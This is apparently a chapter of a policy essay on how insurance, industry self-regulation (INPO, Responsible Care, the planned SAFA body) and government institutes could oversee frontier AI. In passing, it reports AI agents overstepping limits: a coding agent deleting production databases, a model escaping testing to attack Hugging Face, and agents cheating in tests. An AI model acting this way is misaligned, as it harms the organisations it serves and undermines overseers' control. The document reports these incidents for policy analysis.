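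Explosions became rare later in the century even as steam pressures rose. Better steel, welding and the replacement of factory steam engines by electric motors also helped, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the code. The private inspectors had given lawmakers decades of experience to draw on, but it took almost half a century and another disaster before laws began to make unwilling owners follow the inspectors' methods.

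### Electrical fires

Electric wiring became a new cause of fire in the 1880s and 1890s. William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, went to Chicago to check the wiring at the World's Fair of 1893. The next year, fire insurers there financed his testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Its engineers tested whether wires, switches and fittings overheated or caught fire, and later whether fire doors and sprinklers worked. Within a few decades, manufacturers' fees covered the costs instead, which raised the familiar worry about testers who depend financially on the companies whose products they test.

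Manufacturers paid for the UL mark because retailers, wholesalers and insurers looked for it, though no general law required it. Trout and colleagues describe how building and electrical codes still made the standards binding by requiring certain products to carry certification from an approved body such as UL. Insurers created the association that drafts the American electrical code.

By the 1990s this system could move quickly. UL studied a device that cuts off the current when it detects dangerous sparking, and published a standard for it in 1996. The electrical code required the device in 1999, and that three-year gap was much shorter than any in the early history of boilers. By then UL and the people who write the code had been working together for about a century. Trout and colleagues report that American home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to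 about 46,000 in 2019. Government engineers had thought the device could prevent 50% or more. The drop was well short of that partly because older houses don't have the device, and the figures don't separate its effect from that of other improvements.

### Lawsuits and firms that can't pay

If a court will make a company pay for the harm it does, the company has a reason to prevent that harm, and to buy insurance in case it fails. Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to people who win compensation for injuries. In the early 1900s, American states clarified employers' liability and required insurance for injured workers, which created much of the demand for insurers to inspect factories. Insurers then sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

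Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses what happens when a company causes more damage than it can pay for. A company can't lose more than it has. If it has $1 billion and could do $100 billion of harm, it has a financial reason to take only as much care as it would for a $1 billion accident. Its assets limit its loss, just as the amount of cover limits an insurer's. The company also won't choose to buy $100 billion of insurance, because it would be paying to protect money it doesn't have. Lawmakers can require insurance, but only up to the amount insurers can sell.

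Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, asked whether AI developers could survive a judgment of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, smaller developers could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases when he collected the figures in 2025. Both have grown a lot since. Trout concluded that other problems matter more than developers' inability to pay, including the race for market share and rivals benefiting from safety research they didn't pay for. He guessed that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. His guess seems right for a $20 billion accident, but even the biggest companies could not pay for a $1 trillion one.

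American consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. The sums at stake vary widely. A tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company, wants more than $110 million from Google, whose AI search summaries falsely said that a state had sued the company. Since 1996, US law has protected social-media companies from suits over what their users post. AI developers may lack that protection because their models help create the content.

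Lawsuits don't help victims who never find out what happened, and many cases settle in private, so other developers learn little from them. A company can also reduce its liability without reducing the harm. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking, hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about breaches secret. This secrecy can save insurers money, but it makes incident sharing harder.

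### AI insurance in 2025 and 2026

Most insurers that cover AI losses do so unintentionally. They may have to pay for AI's mistakes because their general policies never mention AI and so don't exclude them. By March 2026 this "silent" coverage made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, and insurers won't inspect a risk they don't know they hold.

Many insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy language for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of them, the broadest of which removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability cover. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the insurer W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion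 for claims that arise from AI used "by any person or entity". American regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. But AIG told one regulator that it had no plans to use them. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to buy cover elsewhere.

An insurer that excludes AI losses from a policy has no reason to inspect the customer's AI systems, because it won't pay for losses they cause. The exclusion may also lead customers to look for a separate AI policy, and the insurer selling that policy would have a reason to inspect.

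Several cyber insurers, by contrast, now state that their policies cover AI, but the limits for AI claims can be low. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software used valid credentials to delete the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. A cyber insurer might owe nothing for that loss because nobody had broken in.

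Some insurers sell separate policies for AI. Munich Re's covers errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. Underwriters often price such policies by running simulations to see how frequently a system goes wrong, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much isn't available anywhere.

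The closest equivalent to early UL is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025. To get a certificate, an agent has to reach set scores in tests that outside evaluators repeat every quarter. The standard also prescribes safeguards against invented facts, such as filters that check whether a source supports an answer. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires companies to define their own testing but sets no scores, and ISO will probably revise it about every five years. This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, three of whom, including the lead author, work for the company that owns AIUC-1. They disclose this and acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more burdensome and changes often.

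Nobody has yet published insurance claims data that would show whether certified agents cause fewer losses. Trout and colleagues tried to estimate the general trend from public incident databases, lawsuits and usage figures. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold, so the rate of incidents relative to usage fell by about 80% over the two years. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The figures also mix trivial errors with serious ones, and the worst losses appear to be growing.

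Insurers have better data in their claims files but often keep it private, hoping to price more accurately than their rivals. Large cyber insurers formed a body to pool their data only in 2021, decades after the first cyber policies. Anaesthetists and their insurers, by contrast, jointly studied confidential malpractice claims to find safer methods, and insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better monitoring equipment probably accounts for part of the drop.

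### Which AI risks resemble boilers

Boilers suited insurers because one explosion rarely caused another, insurers could afford to pay for the damage, and inspectors could find many of the faults beforehand. Some AI failures are similar. When a chatbot invents a refund or a coding agent deletes one company's records, the loss is limited, the victim usually notices, and a tester can try to provoke the same failure in advance. These failures are common enough for insurers to learn from. Private demand will probably produce decent testing for such failures, especially if insurers agree on a standard.

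The comparison with boilers is limited because a boiler changes little in the year after an inspection. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, so it would grow about eightfold during a one-year policy, and the customer may replace the model several times. Inspectors would have to return repeatedly, which would raise the insurer's inspection costs.

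Unlike a boiler explosion, a defect in a widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, because three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a single loss of $400 million or $500 million, but not thousands of claims from one shared fault. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have $1 million of cover and use the same model, and a failure of that model would lead them all to claim in full. Cutting the yearly probability of that failure by 0.01 percentage points would reduce expected claims by $1 million a year. If twenty insurers shared the business equally, each would save $50,000 a year and would prefer that another paid for the tests. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such failures for now, which is sensible for the insurers but leaves them with no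 financial reason to test the underlying model.

Some accidents don't involve a customer. In 2025 Trout gave the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face. Customers can't punish this kind of failure by choosing a safer product, so Trout thinks insurers could add more here than they do with faulty products. But insurers would need access to a developer's internal tests, and most new AI insurance policies are for businesses that use finished models.

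Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no coverage above about $50 billion for the largest risks, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Insurers have also never been good at preventing deliberate crime.

Trout proposes a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, which they would ideally own together. It would have few customers, large policies and its own technical staff, much like the insurers that inspect American nuclear plants. The law would also bar each developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. He doesn't expect the companies to set this up unless a government makes them.

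## What competitors build together

Insurers that share a risk would each prefer that another insurer paid for the tests, and AI developers are similarly tempted to leave safety work that helps them all to their competitors. Nuclear utilities, chemical companies and oil companies faced the same temptation, but each industry founded a joint safety programme after a major accident, with very different results.

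### The contribution problem

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a group can fail to do something that would benefit all its members. Suppose n companies can each pay c for a piece of safety work, such as a new test or a thorough account of a failure. Each piece is worth b to every company, including the one that paid. The trouble arises when

b < c < nb

The first inequality means no company would do the work just for its own benefit. The second means the work is worth more to the industry than it costs.

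Suppose there are five companies, with b = 3 and c = 10, in millions of dollars. If all five pay, each receives 5 × 3 = 15 and spends 10, for a gain of 5. A company that stops paying still receives 12 from the other four, so it gains 12 instead of 5. Whatever the others do, not paying saves a company 10 and costs it 3. If every company reasons this way, nobody pays, so nobody gains. The earlier example of a $5 million incident report that saves each of ten developers $2 million has the same structure.

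If the others always notice when a company doesn't pay, a penalty above 7 (c − b) makes paying worthwhile. If they notice only one time in four, the penalty has to exceed 28. Somebody also has to impose the penalty, and each company would rather leave that to others too, because punishing a rival takes time and makes enemies while the benefit goes to everyone.

Companies can sometimes exclude non-payers instead of penalizing them. If a company can't use the other four's work without paying, paying is the better choice. This can work for a private briefing on a software flaw, but not for public trust in the industry, which benefits careless companies as well as careful ones.

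The number of companies that pay also matters. If only three paid, each would spend 10 and receive 9, a loss of 1. Four would gain 2 each, even if the fifth company contributed nothing. If those four agree that all will stop paying as soon as one does, each prefers to stay, since leaving would reduce its gain from 2 to zero. Promising to pay only if rivals do can therefore hold a group together, though it can also lead everyone to stop at once.

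### Reactors, chemicals and oil wells

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power in the United States. Federal law also made every operator help pay for an accident at any plant.

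The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team of about twenty people, some on loan from other utilities, to a plant for roughly two weeks. They watch operators at work, check maintenance and give the managers a confidential report, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. In the early years some executives took little notice. INPO's president then began showing every plant's rating to the assembled chief executives at a closed annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to face executives whose own businesses that plant endangered. The utilities' mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered the ratings when setting premiums.

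Embarrassment did not always work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut it in March 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner that its senior management was at fault, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988. Rees thinks INPO could persuade utilities largely because the NRC backed it.

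Automatic emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how well people run reactors, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same years, so the drop wasn't all due to INPO. INPO also missed some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

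The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1985, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to follow codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and transport. But members assessed their own progress, with no outside inspection required, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

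Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants belonging to 1,500 companies, taken from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report the chemicals they release. They weighted each release by its toxicity and compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and line of business. By this measure, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some estimates they improved more slowly. Companies with relatively dirty plants were also more likely to join. Emissions fell across the whole industry, so members could truthfully advertise progress that the programme had not caused.

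Two later papers by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both from 2013, complicate this result. They estimated in one that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants, and in the other that it cut accidents by about two-thirds. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Where a company keeps most of the benefit of its own care, b may exceed c, and the programme can work without penalties by spreading good methods. The American association began requiring outside certification in 2005.

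The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven workers. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster proposed an offshore equivalent of INPO. It warned against giving the job to the American Petroleum Institute, which had a record of lobbying against safety regulation. In 2011 the institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization.

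The Center accredits the auditors who check companies' safety management systems, and it publishes lessons and pooled figures without naming companies. It has no equivalent of INPO's ratings or of the meeting where chief executives see them. Federal rules now require audits of offshore operators whether or not they belong to the Center. There is little independent evidence on whether the Center has made drilling safer.

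Sanctions are the most obvious difference between the three cases, though three cases are too few to isolate a cause. A utility that INPO rated badly faced embarrassment, higher insurance premiums and perhaps a visit from a regulator that could close its plant, while a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care in the 1990s risked almost nothing.

INPO might not have been able to use its sanctions if its members had been ordinary competitors. Utilities had local monopolies, so one that shared its methods wasn't helping a rival, and state regulators generally let it recover the cost from customers. Oil companies, by contrast, bid against each other for drilling rights and guard their data. The utilities also had more to fear from one another's accidents, because people who feared nuclear power wanted all the reactors shut, while a driver angry with BP could buy petrol from Shell.

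AI developers sell to the same customers and hire the same researchers, and an accident at one could send business to another. This makes them much more like oil companies than utilities. But a failure at one developer also does some harm to the others. After the attack on Hugging Face, officials considered rules for every frontier developer, including those whose agents had stayed in their sandboxes.

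### What AI developers have shared so far

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had agreed to share information about worrying capabilities, vulnerabilities such as new ways to get around a model's safeguards, and threats such as attempts to steal a model.

The Forum publishes technical reports on testing and safety practices. It keeps the members' exchanges confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings they have passed on or what anyone did about them. One use became public in April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to catch Chinese companies copying their models. Those companies collected huge numbers of a model's answers and trained their own systems on them. Each Forum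 member had a clear reason to share, because it was protecting its own product and could expect warnings in return. A company has less to gain from reporting its own failures, which mainly protects other people. The agreement was also only for members, and Hugging Face was not one of the six.

Public disclosure is another contribution that often helps others more than the company that makes it. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, such as where their training data came from, how much computing power they used and how they test for risks.

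| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 36 | 40 | 54 | 48 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 51 | 47 | 60 | 49 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 46 | 41 | 31 | 35 |

Scores rose in 2024 partly because the method changed. The researchers had based the first scores on public documents, but for the second edition they asked companies to submit reports, and many companies included information they had never published. The 2025 edition used different and often harder questions, so the averages don't measure the decline exactly. Reduced disclosure also contributed to the decline. Meta, for example, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

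IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses. Their scores fit the argument that buyers will reward evidence of good practice. The frontier developers' scores suggest that the reward is small when a company can attract customers with a more capable model.

The most demanding promise by any developer was Anthropic's commitment, in its responsible scaling policy of September 2023, to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors were racing ahead.

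OpenAI had already made its own promises conditional. Its 2025 safety framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause makes sense for the company that writes it, because a company that pays alone loses 7 in the five-company example. But if every developer has one, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all the others.

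Anthropic still makes some commitments alone. In September 2026 it promised to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI said it would do the same. This commitment demands far less of a company than a pause would. In November, the Financial Times article *AI advances trigger new safety fears on eve of market debut* (2026) reported that a company, evidently Anthropic, had activated part of its responsible scaling policy as it prepared to list its shares. The rewritten policy therefore still has some effect, though it no longer contains the most demanding promise.

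### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a way to supply the missing penalty. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms and can fine brokers or ban them from the business. The industry funds FINRA, and federal law requires nearly every firm that trades shares for the public to join, so a firm can't escape the rules by resigning. A public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals and can discipline FINRA itself.

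The SEC has had to use that last power. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices to at least 25 cents, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police the dealers, who had a lot of influence over it. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to do so and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement.

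Hassabis's essay prompted talks among the three developers, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* confirms that they were talking before Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September. The developers at first wanted federal oversight. The Trump administration had circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that the order had stalled.

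Reports differ on what stopped the draft. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes its failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Both explanations may be right, since Huang advises Trump informally. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

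OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

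SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also certify auditors and spell out what developers' existing voluntary promises require. In the invoice case, for example, it could have defined "appropriate monitoring". The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought the federal testing centre had too few resources for the job, but they had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

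Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI, Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. For scientific adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the federal testing centre. 李 cautions that the group had not formally approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano also show how few people have the necessary expertise, since SAFA might have to certify METR and would cover OpenAI's models.

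The three companies had not settled who could join or on what terms. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. SAFA would write the tests that determine which models count as "frontier", so those developers could come under its standards later. Meta is unlikely to volunteer. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products.

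If a customer can get a similar model from a developer outside SAFA, the members carry a burden that their competitor avoids. FINRA solves this with compulsory membership, and every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO. No law would require developers to join SAFA, no public regulator would oversee it, and its founders have not published any enforcement powers. On those terms, it would resemble early Responsible Care more than FINRA. Outside certification of auditors would improve on Responsible Care's self-assessment, but a developer that failed an audit could still release its model.

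Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Her proposals include a duty for companies to fix the faults that testers find. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective in AI, but that safety and public trust also require government involvement. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical, and said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation.

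Buyers or insurers could supply some of the missing enforcement. If hospitals bought only from developers that SAFA's auditors had passed, or insurers charged other developers more, a company that left would lose sales or pay higher premiums, even without a law. UL gained much of its influence that way. By the end of November, however, the three companies had not publicly launched SAFA, so buyers and insurers had no certificate to require.

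### Is it a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he disputes who should draft the rules, who may take part and whom the rules serve. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports his view that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. Gomez also has an interest in the outcome, since a standard that suits his larger rivals could be expensive for Cohere to meet.

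Even a good safety code can give the people who write it a way to hurt a competitor, as the boiler code did in 1971. McDonnell & Miller then dominated the American market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. One of its executives was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the code for ASME, the engineers' society that publishes it. He and the chairman, who worked for Hartford Steam Boiler, arranged for ASME to send out a letter that cast doubt on the safety of a device from a smaller rival, Hydrolevel. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable under antitrust law.

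Altman replies that the public is frightened when companies seem likely to put competition before safety, and that it's "great" for the industry to coordinate so that it has enough time. This answers the charge that the companies have no honest reason to talk, but Gomez could accept it and still object to being excluded from the talks.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, shares some of Gomez's suspicion. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes his explanation that developers who ask for both together want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

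Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, answered that the three companies didn't need one to talk about safety and had been doing so for several weeks. Officials from both parties mostly agree with Lehane on the law. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Miller, a practising lawyer, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

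Much of the disagreement comes from treating sharing safety information and agreeing to slow development as the same activity. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies may generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it. A warning about a new way to defeat a model's safeguards is very similar. An agreement to train models more slowly is different, because it limits what competitors produce. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

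SAFA's planned work is mostly on the safer side of this line. Common tests and reporting rules don't require developers to agree on prices or release dates. But the rule that would give the tests some force, barring the release of any model until it passes, would affect release dates. The developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance and say whether it would sue. A federal law also gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust damages if they are open to outsiders, balance different interests and hear appeals. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, but its conditions would address several of Gomez's objections. The argument was still going on in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether coordinating the rollout of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation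 or needs special protection.

That month Gomez's company, Cohere, joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a different arrangement, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Six governments and ten AI companies signed it. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Cohere was evidently willing to make safety promises alongside its larger rivals when governments took part. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

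## What governments build

SAFA can't bind developers that refuse to join, but a government can do so by law. A public testing body needs more than a law, though. To catch the hospital's invoice agent before it altered a supplier's orders, a government would need a body with a mandate to examine such agents, money to run it and staff who understand the agents. The staff would need access to the model and the developer's logs, as well as test methods that expose agents to stray passwords. Someone would also need the power to make the developer fix whatever the staff found.

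The parts of these institutions develop at different speeds. A president or minister can create a mandate within weeks, though a successor can cancel it just as quickly. A law lasts longer but often takes years to pass. Funding usually has to wait for an annual budget. Hiring is slow because AI companies pay researchers far more than governments do, and security checks can add months. Without a law, officials have to negotiate access with one developer at a time. Test methods require research, and official standards also require agreement among companies with different interests. Enforcement powers often come last, because a legislature has to define the duties and give companies time to comply.

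### Rules written before anyone was hurt

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Nobody was known to have fallen ill from such an experiment. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that the group thought most dangerous, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

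The NIH set up the committee that October. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk, so low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside. They thought a few experiments should not go ahead. The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines and issued them in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

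The NIH could move fairly quickly because it already had most of the six parts. It had staff and a budget, researchers had to describe their experiments to get its grants, and it could withdraw grants from those who broke the rules. The methods were harder to develop. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, needed more than a year to breed a strain of bacteria weak enough for the riskier work.

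Scientists could agree to a pause because few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran them mostly knew one another. By waiting, they lost months of research but no sales. In a 2008 article in *Nature*, Berg argued that scientists at public institutions have to act early, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate a field.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists were making public policy in private. Susan Wright's history *Molecular Politics* (1994) develops this criticism. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, which reduced the problem to laboratory safety, something scientists could handle themselves. The NIH was also promoting the research it regulated, and its guidelines did not bind private companies. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered bills to cover companies but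 passed none. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, by contrast regretted having signed the 1974 letter because he had come to think the danger was imaginary.

The NIH began to relax the rules within three years, as the feared accidents did not happen. The case shows that people can build an institution before any harm occurs, but it is weak evidence that the institution was adequate, because the institution may never have dealt with a dangerous organism. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they disagree about whether to slow down. Private investors fund most of their work, so no agency can stop a project by withdrawing a grant.

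### The UK institute

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and reported directly to the prime minister. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, when the UK hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park.

*The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) traces the idea of such institutes to that summit and describes how the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU soon followed. Governments acted because ChatGPT had alarmed or impressed them, not because of an accident, and then they copied one another. This fits a version of the pressure claim in which a visible advance in capability prompts governments to act as a disaster would, though the copying produced very different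 bodies.

The UK dealt with the hiring problem by offering some researchers up to about £145,000 a year, well above ordinary civil-service pay, and by recruiting senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff and had tested five models. A year later it had over 100 and an annual budget of about £66 million. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security and away from matters such as bias.

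The institute found it harder to get access to models than to hire staff. Mohanty and Bharadwaj note that before Bletchley, companies had only briefed officials on the risks of their models. At the summit, the companies committed to independent testing, but in April 2024 *Politico* reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the institute test a model before release. Access improved later that year, but no law required it, so Anthropic was free to release Mythos 5.1 in 2026 without the institute's tests, whatever the institute's staffing or methods.

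### The US institute under three names

The Biden administration announced an American AI safety institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Congress allowed it very little money, up to $10 million for its first year. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That November, about a year after it was announced, it and its British counterpart published the results of a joint pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

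President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he took office in January 2025. The institute's director left in February, and the administration left the institute out of that month's AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

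Much of the work continued, but its emphasis changed. CAISI became industry's main point of contact in the government and began studying foreign rivals' systems, starting with a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's wider consortium on AI, which had about 280 member organisations, also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings or results.

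CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order of 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The mission on its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on "demonstrable risks", and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The examples do not include agents that ignore their limits, like those that attacked Hugging Face, but the centre does study such agents. It has published research on agents that cheat in tests, and it wrote the October guidance on incidents during training.

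CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director has filled in since. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

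Comparing these two institutes is one of the tests proposed earlier for the sufficiency claim. Britain and the United States use the same models, most of them American, yet the United States spends far less on testing them. From 2024 to 2026, capability rose steeply while the American centre lost leaders and its budget stayed about the same. Growth in capability alone can't explain the difference in spending or the American centre's lack of growth.

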